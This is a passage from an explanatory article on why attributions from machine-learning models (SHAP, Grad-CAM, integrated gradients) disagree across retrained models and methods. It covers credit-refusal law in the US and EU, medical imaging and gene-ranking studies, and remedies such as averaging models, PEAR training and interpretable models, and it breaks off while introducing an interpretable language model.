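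The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate. In 2023 it stated that lenders may not pick the closest reason from a sample form if that reason is inaccurate. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether a circular still stands before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies with or without the circulars.

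### Explanations in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

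The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might meet this requirement by explaining how far different data would have led to a different result, but not by providing a complex formula or a description of every step, which the customer could not understand. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

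A company can check an explanation of how different data would change the result just by running its model on the changed data. This makes the explanation easier to check than an attribution, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the company uses SHAP or integrated gradients.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it treats as high-risk unless they are used to detect fraud. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give the lender instructions that explain how to interpret its output and mention known circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that unstable explanations are one such circumstance. That is a reasonable reading, but the warning would go to the lender, not the applicant.

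The AI Act's *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives applicants their own right to ask the lender to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this right may have limited effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. It could still help when a loan officer makes the final decision, since the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

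In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and national supervision.

Article 13 is among the postponed requirements, but it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The amended dates, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpone only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The GDPR right applies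 in any case.

### Does it matter what another model would have said?

One view is that a notice is accurate if it gives the reasons from the model used to refuse the applicant, and that the reasons from other models are irrelevant. Regulation B concerns the factors that the lender actually scored, the Court of Justice referred to the principles actually applied, and Article 86 concerns the decision taken. Brunet and colleagues partly accept this argument, since a faithful explanation should change when the model does.

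This view doesn't justify giving an applicant inconsistent reasons when two methods explain the same model's decision, because the lender can't attribute the difference to another model. The lender also has to keep the exact model that made each decision. If it retrains its model every month and runs SHAP on the latest version when an applicant complains, it may explain a model that never assessed that person.

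The opposing view is that a reason is arbitrary if it depends on a random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. The notice cites insufficient income with one seed and excessive debt relative to income with another. The paper reports that 28% of the reasons changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 20% at 0.3, so a stronger correlation doesn't always make notices less stable.

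How serious an inconsistent explanation is depends on whether the decision changes too. If a model trained with another random seed would have approved the applicant, the decision is partly a matter of chance, and a better explanation wouldn't fix that. If the applicant would have been refused whatever the seed, the refusal isn't due to chance. But Brunet and colleagues point out that the explanation may be of little value, or even harmful, unless the lender guarantees how long it will keep the model.

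An explanation can still help people challenge a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people do so effectively. An applicant who learns that the bank counted three missed payments can show that there were only two, whatever another model would have output.

The first view fits the wording of the current rules better. None of them expressly requires a lender to tell applicants whether a different random seed would have changed the reasons. The second view is more convincing as a criticism of those rules, because many applicants will read a list of reasons as advice.

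### Choosing a convenient explanation

If many models are equally good, a developer can choose the one whose explanation is easiest to defend. Kumar and colleagues call this a moral hazard. If an awkward reason appears in half of the equally good networks, a developer who trains five of them independently has a 97% chance of getting at least one without it. Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which people viewed a bail model's predictions favourably when its explanation relied less on race and gender.

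Choosing a network by its explanation isn't always deceptive. If a bank picks a network that really relies less on sex, it improves its decisions as well as its explanations, provided that the explanation is faithful and no other feature acts as a proxy for sex.

Choosing the method or the baseline after seeing the results is harder to defend, because it changes the stated reasons without changing any decision. A bank can guard against this by fixing both before it assesses any applicants and recording the choice. Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers test how much a model's explanations vary before deploying it, and that regulators ask whether banks include this in their risk management.

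### Discrimination audits

An auditor may use attributions to check whether a model relies on sex or race, or on a proxy such as postcode. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares such audits to a coin flip when features overlap. In its example, postcode ranks third in importance after one training run and eighth after another. The paper concludes that the audit's result depends on the training run's random seed, not on how much the model relies on postcode.

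This overstates the problem, because the paper's own loan data contained no unstable pairs of correlated features. The paper also estimates that an audit of three protected characteristics would get all three right only one time in eight, but this assumes that the results are independent and that each has a 50% chance of being right.

The two networks in the postcode example may also rely on postcode to different degrees. An auditor should report what the network in use does, but it would be a mistake to assume that the lender's next network will do the same.

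A more basic problem is that attributions don't measure unequal treatment. Suppose everyone with a high income lives in the north of a town and everyone else lives in the south. In one ethnic group, 80 of 100 applicants live in the north, and in another, 50 of 100 do. One network approves people with high incomes, while another approves people from the north. SHAP with independent drawing attributes the first network's decisions entirely to income and the second's entirely to postcode, so an auditor checking for the use of postcode would object only to the second. Yet both networks approve the same people, 80% of one group and 50% of the other.

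An auditor who compares approval rates will find the same gap in both networks. This comparison doesn't show what causes the gap or whether the lender can justify it. Attributions may help identify the cause, particularly with conditional drawing, which can reveal that income and postcode carry the same information.

To compare approval rates, the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and lenders often don't have this information. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act may help. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The amendment also allows organisations that use these systems, which would include lenders, to do this where it is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Approval rates can change when a lender retrains its model, so auditors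 need to repeat the comparison for each new version.

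## What do inconsistent explanations mean for medicine and science?

Unlike a loan applicant who asks why a lender's model refused them, doctors and scientists usually want to know about something outside the model, such as where a lung is diseased or which genes behave differently in cancer. An explanation can mislead them by misdescribing the model, or by correctly describing a model that relies on the wrong thing.

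An explanation that highlights the wrong part of a scan can mislead one diagnosis, but the doctor can still examine the scan and order other tests. In science, a ranking of genes published as a finding can lead other laboratories to study the wrong genes for years, because their researchers never see the equally accurate models that would have ranked different genes highest.

### Retrained chest X-ray networks

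Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks of the same design to detect fluid in the lungs, using 77,483 chest X-rays. The networks differed only in the random seed or the order of the training images, and were about 76% accurate.

To compare two networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the pair is

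$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 100% when the classifier can only guess and 0% when it is always right. It averaged 33% for SHAP, which corresponds to a classifier accuracy of about 83%, and 17% for integrated gradients.

Consistency depends on how reliably a classifier can tell two networks' explanations apart, so a consistency of 33% doesn't mean that a third of each explanation stayed the same. Suppose one network gives a certain pixel an attribution of 0.50 on every X-ray, and another gives it 0.51. The classifier can always tell them apart, so the consistency is 0, although no doctor would notice the difference. In Watson and colleagues' examples, the explanations differed both in the lungs and heart and in the background of the image.

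They contrast the 33% with 94% for support vector machines, but they tested those only on handwritten digits, where single networks scored between 0% and 7%. A gap is expected because training a support vector machine on fixed data has one best solution, regardless of the random seed.

To find out whether the explanation method or the model caused the inconsistency, the researchers checked how well the attributions predicted changes in the output and how much they shifted when the input changed slightly. Both measures correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3), so the researchers concluded that the models were the cause. Weak correlations alone can't establish this, because they don't show that the explanations were faithful. The result for integrated gradients is better evidence, because that method can give two networks different attributions only if they compute different functions.

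### Do saliency maps mark the disease?

Many medical studies use a method called Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image network produces small grids, each recording where in the image one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid $A^k$ by the average gradient of the output with respect to its cells, $\alpha_k$, adds the grids up and removes negative values:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

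For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, such a grid may have only 7 × 7 cells. Each cell then covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, so the map is coarse.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency-map methods, including Grad-CAM, on X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They scored how well each method's maps picked out the diseased area (1 is perfect) and how similar the maps were for two separately trained networks (1 is identical). For comparison, they trained other networks specifically to locate the disease.

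| Test | Disease | Saliency methods, worst to best | Network trained to locate disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the disease | Collapsed lung | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.40 |
| | Pneumonia | 0.16 to 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Similarity, same design | Collapsed lung | 0.18 to 0.64 | 0.98 |
| | Pneumonia | 0.27 to 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Similarity, different designs | Collapsed lung | 0.17 to 0.49 | |
| | Pneumonia | 0.18 to 0.75 | |

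The researchers also tried a single map of where the disease usually appears, using it for every patient. It scored 0.14 for collapsed lungs and 0.47 for pneumonia. Only one saliency method, XRAI, did significantly better.

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was also the most consistent method. But after Arun and colleagues randomised all the network's weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than two random patients' maps resembled each other. Some of its consistency therefore came from the image rather than from what the network had learned.

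*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the correct area was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. It did beat them on two findings. When only the brightest point of its heatmap had to fall inside the correct area, it was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

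A network can detect something well even when its saliency map fails to highlight it. The networks in this study were excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the network or the saliency method causes such errors. For example, if a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube instead of the lung and score badly on this test.

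The problem persists in more recent work. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

### Four equally accurate malaria detectors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained four networks to recognise malaria-infected blood cells. The networks' accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 96.3%. A statistical test found no significant difference, although a comparison over five rounds of cross-validation could easily miss a small one.

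For three of the networks, they compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which uses the same kind of grids but weights each one by the network's confidence when the grid masks the image. Where the two methods disagreed depended on the network:

- near the parasite's outer edge for EfficientNet-B0
- inside the parasite for ResNet-18
- along fine internal structures for MobileNetV3

Integrated gradients and SHAP also disagreed, but in scattered specks that are hard to interpret. If a clinic replaced its network with an equally accurate one, its explanation methods could therefore disagree about a different part of the cell. The researchers described these patterns from example maps, so the study doesn't show how common each one is.

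The maps did contain real information. When the researchers covered the image piece by piece, starting with the pieces that a map ranked highest, the networks' confidence fell faster than when the order was random. This held for all four methods.

The rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps of clean and noisy images stayed above 0.9 with mild noise but fell as the noise increased. Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that explanations can become unreliable at noise levels plausible in a clinic, even when the predictions remain correct. Their most extreme cases are weaker evidence for this, because an explanation ought to change when the network has stopped recognising the parasite. EfficientNet-B0 had the least stable maps, but under the heaviest noise it was right only about half the time, roughly what guessing between two answers would achieve.

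### What do doctors do with explanations?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of the system but had a less clear effect on their decisions. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts did better in several studies. The review describes the evidence as methodologically fragile.

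One of the larger experiments found that explanations slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using AI predictions, with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well, though some of these individual changes were probably due to chance.

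Other studies found little effect on clinicians' decisions. Clinicians in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They found the AI's predictions and saliency maps useful, especially when these matched their own reasoning, but they had limited effect on the diagnoses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors followed an AI's suggestions about as often with an explanation as without one.

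An explanation may make bad advice more convincing. The prescription study cites an earlier experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs. The researchers deliberately included poor recommendations, and explanations did not protect doctors from them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in most studies. It warns that they are not a foolproof way to detect a model's errors, because they can encourage too much trust.

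These experiments compare having an explanation with having none. They don't give doctors two conflicting explanations of the same scan, so they can't show how much harm the inconsistency itself does.

### Finding faults in a network

Even an unreliable explanation can help an engineer find a fault. Watson and colleagues describe networks that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token that radiologists placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the networks' predictions were reasonably accurate until researchers tried them on X-rays from other hospitals. A map with a bright spot on the token, far from the lungs, would give a doctor good reason to investigate.

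*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) criticises saliency maps for highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artifacts, although such a map is correct and useful if the network relies on those features. The review's stronger objection is that maps rarely distinguish features that drive a prediction from those that merely accompany it. When a map happens to match medical intuition, doctors may wrongly think they understand the model.

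Several studies support using maps as a warning sign:

- In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), four algorithms for diagnosing growths in the bowel were more accurate when more of the growth was highlighted.
- In *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026), a network outlined lesions in 47 patients. The outlines tended to be better when more of the attribution fell inside the lesion, with a correlation of 0.41.
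- Kanamugire and Djoumessi cite a study in which Grad-CAM helped trace many errors in malaria detection to staining artifacts or ambiguous cells.

However, the link is loose enough, with a correlation of 0.41, that many patients have a tidy map but a poor outline. Other studies assume the link without testing it. For example, *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (2026) treats attribution outside the brain as a sign that the network has learned something irrelevant. That is plausible, but the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues is a reason for caution, because maps highlighted the watermark about equally whether or not it had been a clue in training.

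A suspicious highlight therefore needs a second test, such as covering the token and running the network again, or trying the network at another hospital. Inconsistent explanations matter less when such a test is available, because the map only has to suggest what to check. A map with no suspicious highlights doesn't show that the network is reliable, and a retrained network needs checking again because it may rely on a different mark.

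### Gene lists that depend on a tuning range

In genetics, researchers often train a model to distinguish diseased from healthy tissue and then publish the genes with the largest attributions. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, tested this practice with 10,000 logistic regression models that used 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Each model used a different combination of one of 100 data splits and one of 100 strengths of a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression has only one best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so the seed did not affect the results.

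Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But they ranked different genes highly. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models, but in none for weakly penalised models. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and in 87 for weakly penalised models.

A small linear regression shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.8, neither is correlated with gene C, and all three are on the same scale. The strong penalty below adds 9 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error.

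| Gene | Correlation with outcome | Weight, no penalty | Weight, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Without a penalty, gene B gets no weight because A already carries its information. With the strong penalty, sharing weight between A and B is penalized less than putting it all on A, so B moves from last place to second. The two formulas predict almost equally well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.52 between prediction and outcome.

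Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers. Each tried ten penalties on ten splits of the data, averaged the explanations and reported the top 50 genes. Each did this twice, once with a range centred on strong penalties and once with one centred on weak penalties. The models' average accuracy differed by 0.06 points between the two ranges. Twelve genes typical of weakly penalised models appeared in no report from the strong-penalty range, and seven of the twelve genes typical of strongly penalised models appeared in no report from the weak-penalty range.

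The choice of range would change what a laboratory studies next. If two researchers used different ranges, and each set aside the 25 genes that all the models shared and studied the next ten, their lists would share only 2.4 genes on average. A gene missing from one list may still be worth studying. HMGCS2 was absent from every report based on the weak range, but independent laboratory studies have found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue.

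The simulation doesn't show which list is better, or that real researchers choose genes this way. Models with strong penalties were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, which is a slight reason to prefer them. But the difference was far less than one point, and Bensmail treats models within one point of each other as equally accurate. If a researcher reports only the final list, readers can't tell that another was possible.

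Bensmail also reconstructed a published search for disease markers and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging the explanations gave a list of 50 genes, but even the closest-matching model had only 23 of them in its own top 50. No gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Explaining the models on the same patients didn't make the explanations agree, so the models themselves must have differed.

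### When do explanations recover real effects?

Some business researchers also treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world rather than about the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this. In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

To test whether this works, they created 81 datasets from known formulas, trained the best model they could find for each and compared its explanations with the formula. They used two measures:

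- Direction is how often an attribution and the true outcome move the same way when one feature changes.
- Strength is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the explanations and their true importance.

SHAP and LIME both explained models well on average but badly on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than guessing. Less accurate models had worse explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee good ones. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20 across ten models with accuracies within 3 points of each other. Correlation between features was the main property of the data linked to poor results.

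The test calculated true importance by applying SHAP or LIME to the formula that generated the data. It therefore shows whether the trained model had learned the right relationships, but not whether SHAP or LIME defines importance well.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether researchers can use agreement among good models to detect poor explanations. For each dataset, they measured how similar the ten best models were in their explanations and in their predictions. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with the recovery of true effects.

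| Method | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When good models ranked the features similarly, the ranking was usually closer to the truth. Agreement was much less reliable for judging whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, which is often what a manager or policymaker most wants to know. Agreement between predictions was almost no help in judging the ranking.

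Checking whether models agree also can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as the one caused by the bank's accounting error. The simulated data included every feature that affected the outcome, but when real data leaves out a cause, every good model can rely on the same correlated feature in its place.

Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. Their example is a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those features with a method designed for causal questions.

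## What makes explanations more consistent, and at what cost?

Wang and colleagues found that agreement among good models is a sign of a sound ranking. One remedy for inconsistent explanations is therefore to train several models and report what their explanations have in common. Other remedies change the question, the training or the type of model.

### Averaging over retrained models

DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, trains M models independently, usually with different seeds, and averages the importance of each feature:

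$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

Here $\varphi_j(f_i)$ is the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ in model $f_i$. The bank still uses a single model for its decisions, and only the explanation changes.

Averaging helps because the effects of different seeds partly cancel. Suppose debt is on average 0.05 more important than income, and this gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 31% of individual models then rank income above debt. The average gap over M models varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.1/√M. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the number of models needed as

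$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and the brackets mean rounding up. In this example σ²/Δ² is 4, and 2.71 × 4 = 10.84, so the bank needs 11 models. The constant is 1.645 squared and stands for a 5% chance that the averaged ranking puts the two features in the wrong order. For a 1% chance, the constant would be 5.41 and the bank would need 22 models.

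The paper suggests estimating Δ and σ from five pilot models, which gives only a rough answer. With five models, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.045, almost as large as the gap itself. If the pilot gave an estimated gap of 0.10, the formula would give a requirement of only three models.

Features of similar importance need far more models. For the perimeter and area measurements in the tumour data, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, and the formula gives about 120 models. If two features are equally important, no number of models is enough.

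In a test on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeating SHAP on resampled data for a single model had no effect, because it reduces only sampling noise. Another method left features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped. Its flip rate was 3.1%, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs.

Training 25 models is often unnecessary. *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes starting with 5 and adding more only if some pairs remain unclear. Across 37 datasets, it estimates that this would take about 12 models on average.

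### Ties, and the model in use

In theory, DASH gives equally important features a tie. But their averages are exactly equal only if each feature dominates in the same number of models, which rarely happens in practice. An analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring ties, such as the test statistic

$$Z = \frac{|\hat\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

where the hats mark estimates from the M models. If Z is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie. This test is stricter than the formula for the number of models. With 11 models, the averages in the example have the right order 95% of the time, but Z is typically only about 1.66, so the test would usually report a tie. The bank would need about 32 models for an 80% chance of passing.

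A retrained model can still reverse the order of a pair that passes the test. The paper's flip rate of at most about 2.5% for passing pairs applies only to the averaged ranking. With 25 models, a pair can just pass even though 35% of the individual models reverse it.

More seriously, the average may not describe any actual model. Suppose one of the bank's models uses only the income column from tax records, and another uses only the identical column from payroll records. Averaging their explanations gives each column half the credit, which is wrong for both models. An average also can't replace the reasons a lender owes a refused applicant.

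The bank could instead make its decisions with the average score of all its models. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that averaging several models' SHAP values for one person gives the SHAP values of the models' average score. The averaged explanation would then be faithful to the system in use, but the bank would have to maintain and run every model. The result doesn't apply to the absolute values that DASH averages. If a feature adds a point in one model and subtracts a point in another, it has no effect on their average score, but its average absolute value is 1.

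### Keeping only what every good model supports

Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only the comparisons that hold across all good models. The result is a partial order, which can rank one feature above another or leave the two unranked.

Researchers trained five neural networks on artificial data with four features and explained a prediction for which the first two features were equally important by design. The average SHAP value across the networks was higher for the second feature (4.65) than for the first (3.90). Four of the networks ranked the two features in that order, but the one that disagreed was the second most accurate. The partial order leaves the first two features unranked relative to each other and places both above the third, and the third above the fourth.

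The researchers prove that every comparison in a partial order also holds in the averaged ranking, but the partial order often contains less information. Training more models makes the average more reliable, but it can remove comparisons from the partial order, which requires all models to agree. In the example of debt and income, 11 models are enough for a fairly reliable average, but the chance that all 11 rank debt higher is below 2%. Even if only 1% of models rank two features the other way, the chance that 100 models all agree is 37%.

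The method can check the whole Rashomon set for some model classes, including random forests and additive regression models, but not for neural networks. An analyst can only train a sample of networks, and the explanation of the next one might conflict with all the earlier explanations.

### Splitting the data into regions

Averages and partial orders deal with differences between models. GRANITE, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, instead addresses differences between explanation methods by dividing the data into regions where those methods agree.

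One of their examples contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is 1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half. For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, this term adds 6 to the prediction. Methods divide the 6 points differently:

| Method | Attribution of x₁, all cases | Attribution of x₁, only cases with x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add x₁ on its own | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 6 |
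| Remove x₁ from the full set | 6 | 6 |

Among cases with x₂ = 1, the term is 3x₁, so there is no interaction to divide. Explaining each region separately can also remove disagreement caused by correlation. For example, if two features are correlated only because both depend on the type of customer, then within each type, drawing feature values independently or conditionally gives the same explanation.

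GRANITE finds the regions the way a decision tree does. It tries different splits of the data, keeps the one that most reduces the difference between two methods, and then splits the resulting groups again.

The regional explanation is narrower because it compares the case only with others in the same region. It attributes nothing to x₂, since x₂ has the same value for every case there. A reader who sees the attributions without the rule that defines the region would wrongly conclude that x₂ doesn't matter.

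Using too many regions makes the agreement between methods meaningless. If every region contained a single case, each case would be its own baseline, so all the attributions would be zero and the methods would agree perfectly. Herbinger and colleagues therefore look for a few regions that people can understand. Even then, two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a boundary can get different explanations.

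### Training a network so that methods agree

Another approach is to change the network itself. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty to training for disagreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. They call the method PEAR. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl[\mu s + (1-\mu)p\bigr]$$

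Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations and $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their scores. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations. The printed formula has a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement, so a minus sign must be intended.

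The researchers trained small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, they measured the share of feature pairs that two methods ranked in the same order.

| Pair of methods | Ordinary training | PEAR, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and integrated gradients | 87% | 96% |
| SmoothGrad and LIME | 56% | 79% |

The second result is more impressive, because neither method was part of the penalty and random rankings would already agree on 50% of pairs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices. On all three datasets, the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

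The methods may agree more because the network has become simpler, or because it has learned to produce explanations that are alike but uninformative. To test the second possibility, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features unrelated to the outcome. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of predictions with ordinary training and 9.1% with PEAR. For SmoothGrad on data from a bank's marketing campaign, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%.

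These results make it unlikely that the explanations are just noise, but they don't show that the explanations rank the real features correctly. The explanations could be more alike without being more faithful to the model.

Some evidence suggests that the networks became simpler. The gradient and integrated gradients agree when the gradient is constant from the baseline to the input, as in a linear model, and PEAR made the networks more nearly linear. But when the researchers instead penalised large weights, the networks also became more nearly linear, yet the methods agreed hardly any better. The researchers concluded that linearity alone isn't enough to make the methods agree. This result may partly reflect how they measured linearity. They used the average gap between the network's output and the best linear fit, which penalising large weights can shrink just by making all the outputs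 smaller.

PEAR also produces a different model from the one the bank would otherwise have used, so it can change who gets a loan, whereas smoothing an explanation leaves the bank's decisions unchanged. Because PEAR compares explanation methods on a single network, it doesn't ensure that two retrained networks will have the same explanation.

### Using a model that people can read

A bank can avoid disagreement between methods by using a model simple enough to read. Many people assume that this lowers accuracy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that it often doesn't, because a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models:

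1. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same outputs.
2. If the Rashomon set is large, it has room for many separate neighbourhoods of a given size.
3. Each neighbourhood contains at least one simple model, so the larger the set, the more simple and accurate models it must contain.

They expect simple models to do well at predicting events such as loan defaults and reoffending, because noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set. The first step is an assumption, and it fails if the simple class is too limited. For example, a short decision tree can approximate many functions that a linear formula cannot.

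Their main example is a loan dataset with 23 features, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black-box models. An eight-layer neural network was 72.2% accurate. A decision tree with seven leaves and a points system with 11 features were about as accurate. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so a one-point difference could have gone unnoticed, which might matter to a large lender.

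Readable models can still disagree with one another. The table shows how much each model's loss increased when the researchers shuffled one feature.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
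| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The last two models are the easiest to read. Logistic regression relies most on the share of the credit limit used, which has little effect in the additive model. A person can read the reasons for a refusal directly from either model, but the reasons may change if the bank switches from one to the other.

Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an advantage. For some simple model classes, a computer can now list every good model, and the user can choose one that fits their knowledge of the subject or treats groups more fairly. For COMPAS, they display 1,365 good decision trees. With such a list, the bank can give a reason for choosing its model, but it can also more easily pick one with a convenient explanation.

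Readable models can also reveal errors in the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped correct the data, which improved accuracy.

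The argument does not extend to most work with images and language. Rudin contrasts noisy problems such as predicting ozone levels, where nobody expects near-perfect accuracy, with recognising a chair in a picture, where the correct label is settled. If the labels follow a complicated rule without noise, the Rashomon set may be very small, and complex networks do far better in practice. The distinction is not exact, since doctors can disagree about the right label for an X-ray.

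How much accuracy a simple model loses also depends on what it is trained to predict. A bank that trains one on real loans may lose no accuracy, because noise in the loan outcomes limits every model. If the bank instead trains a simple model to imitate an existing network, it will probably lose some accuracy, because the network's outputs follow a complicated rule with no noise.

### Language models with built-in concepts

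For language, some engineers add readable parts to a large network rather than replacing it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, the model represents the text using more than 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones that it learns in training. The score of each possible next piece of text, $y$, is then an exact sum:

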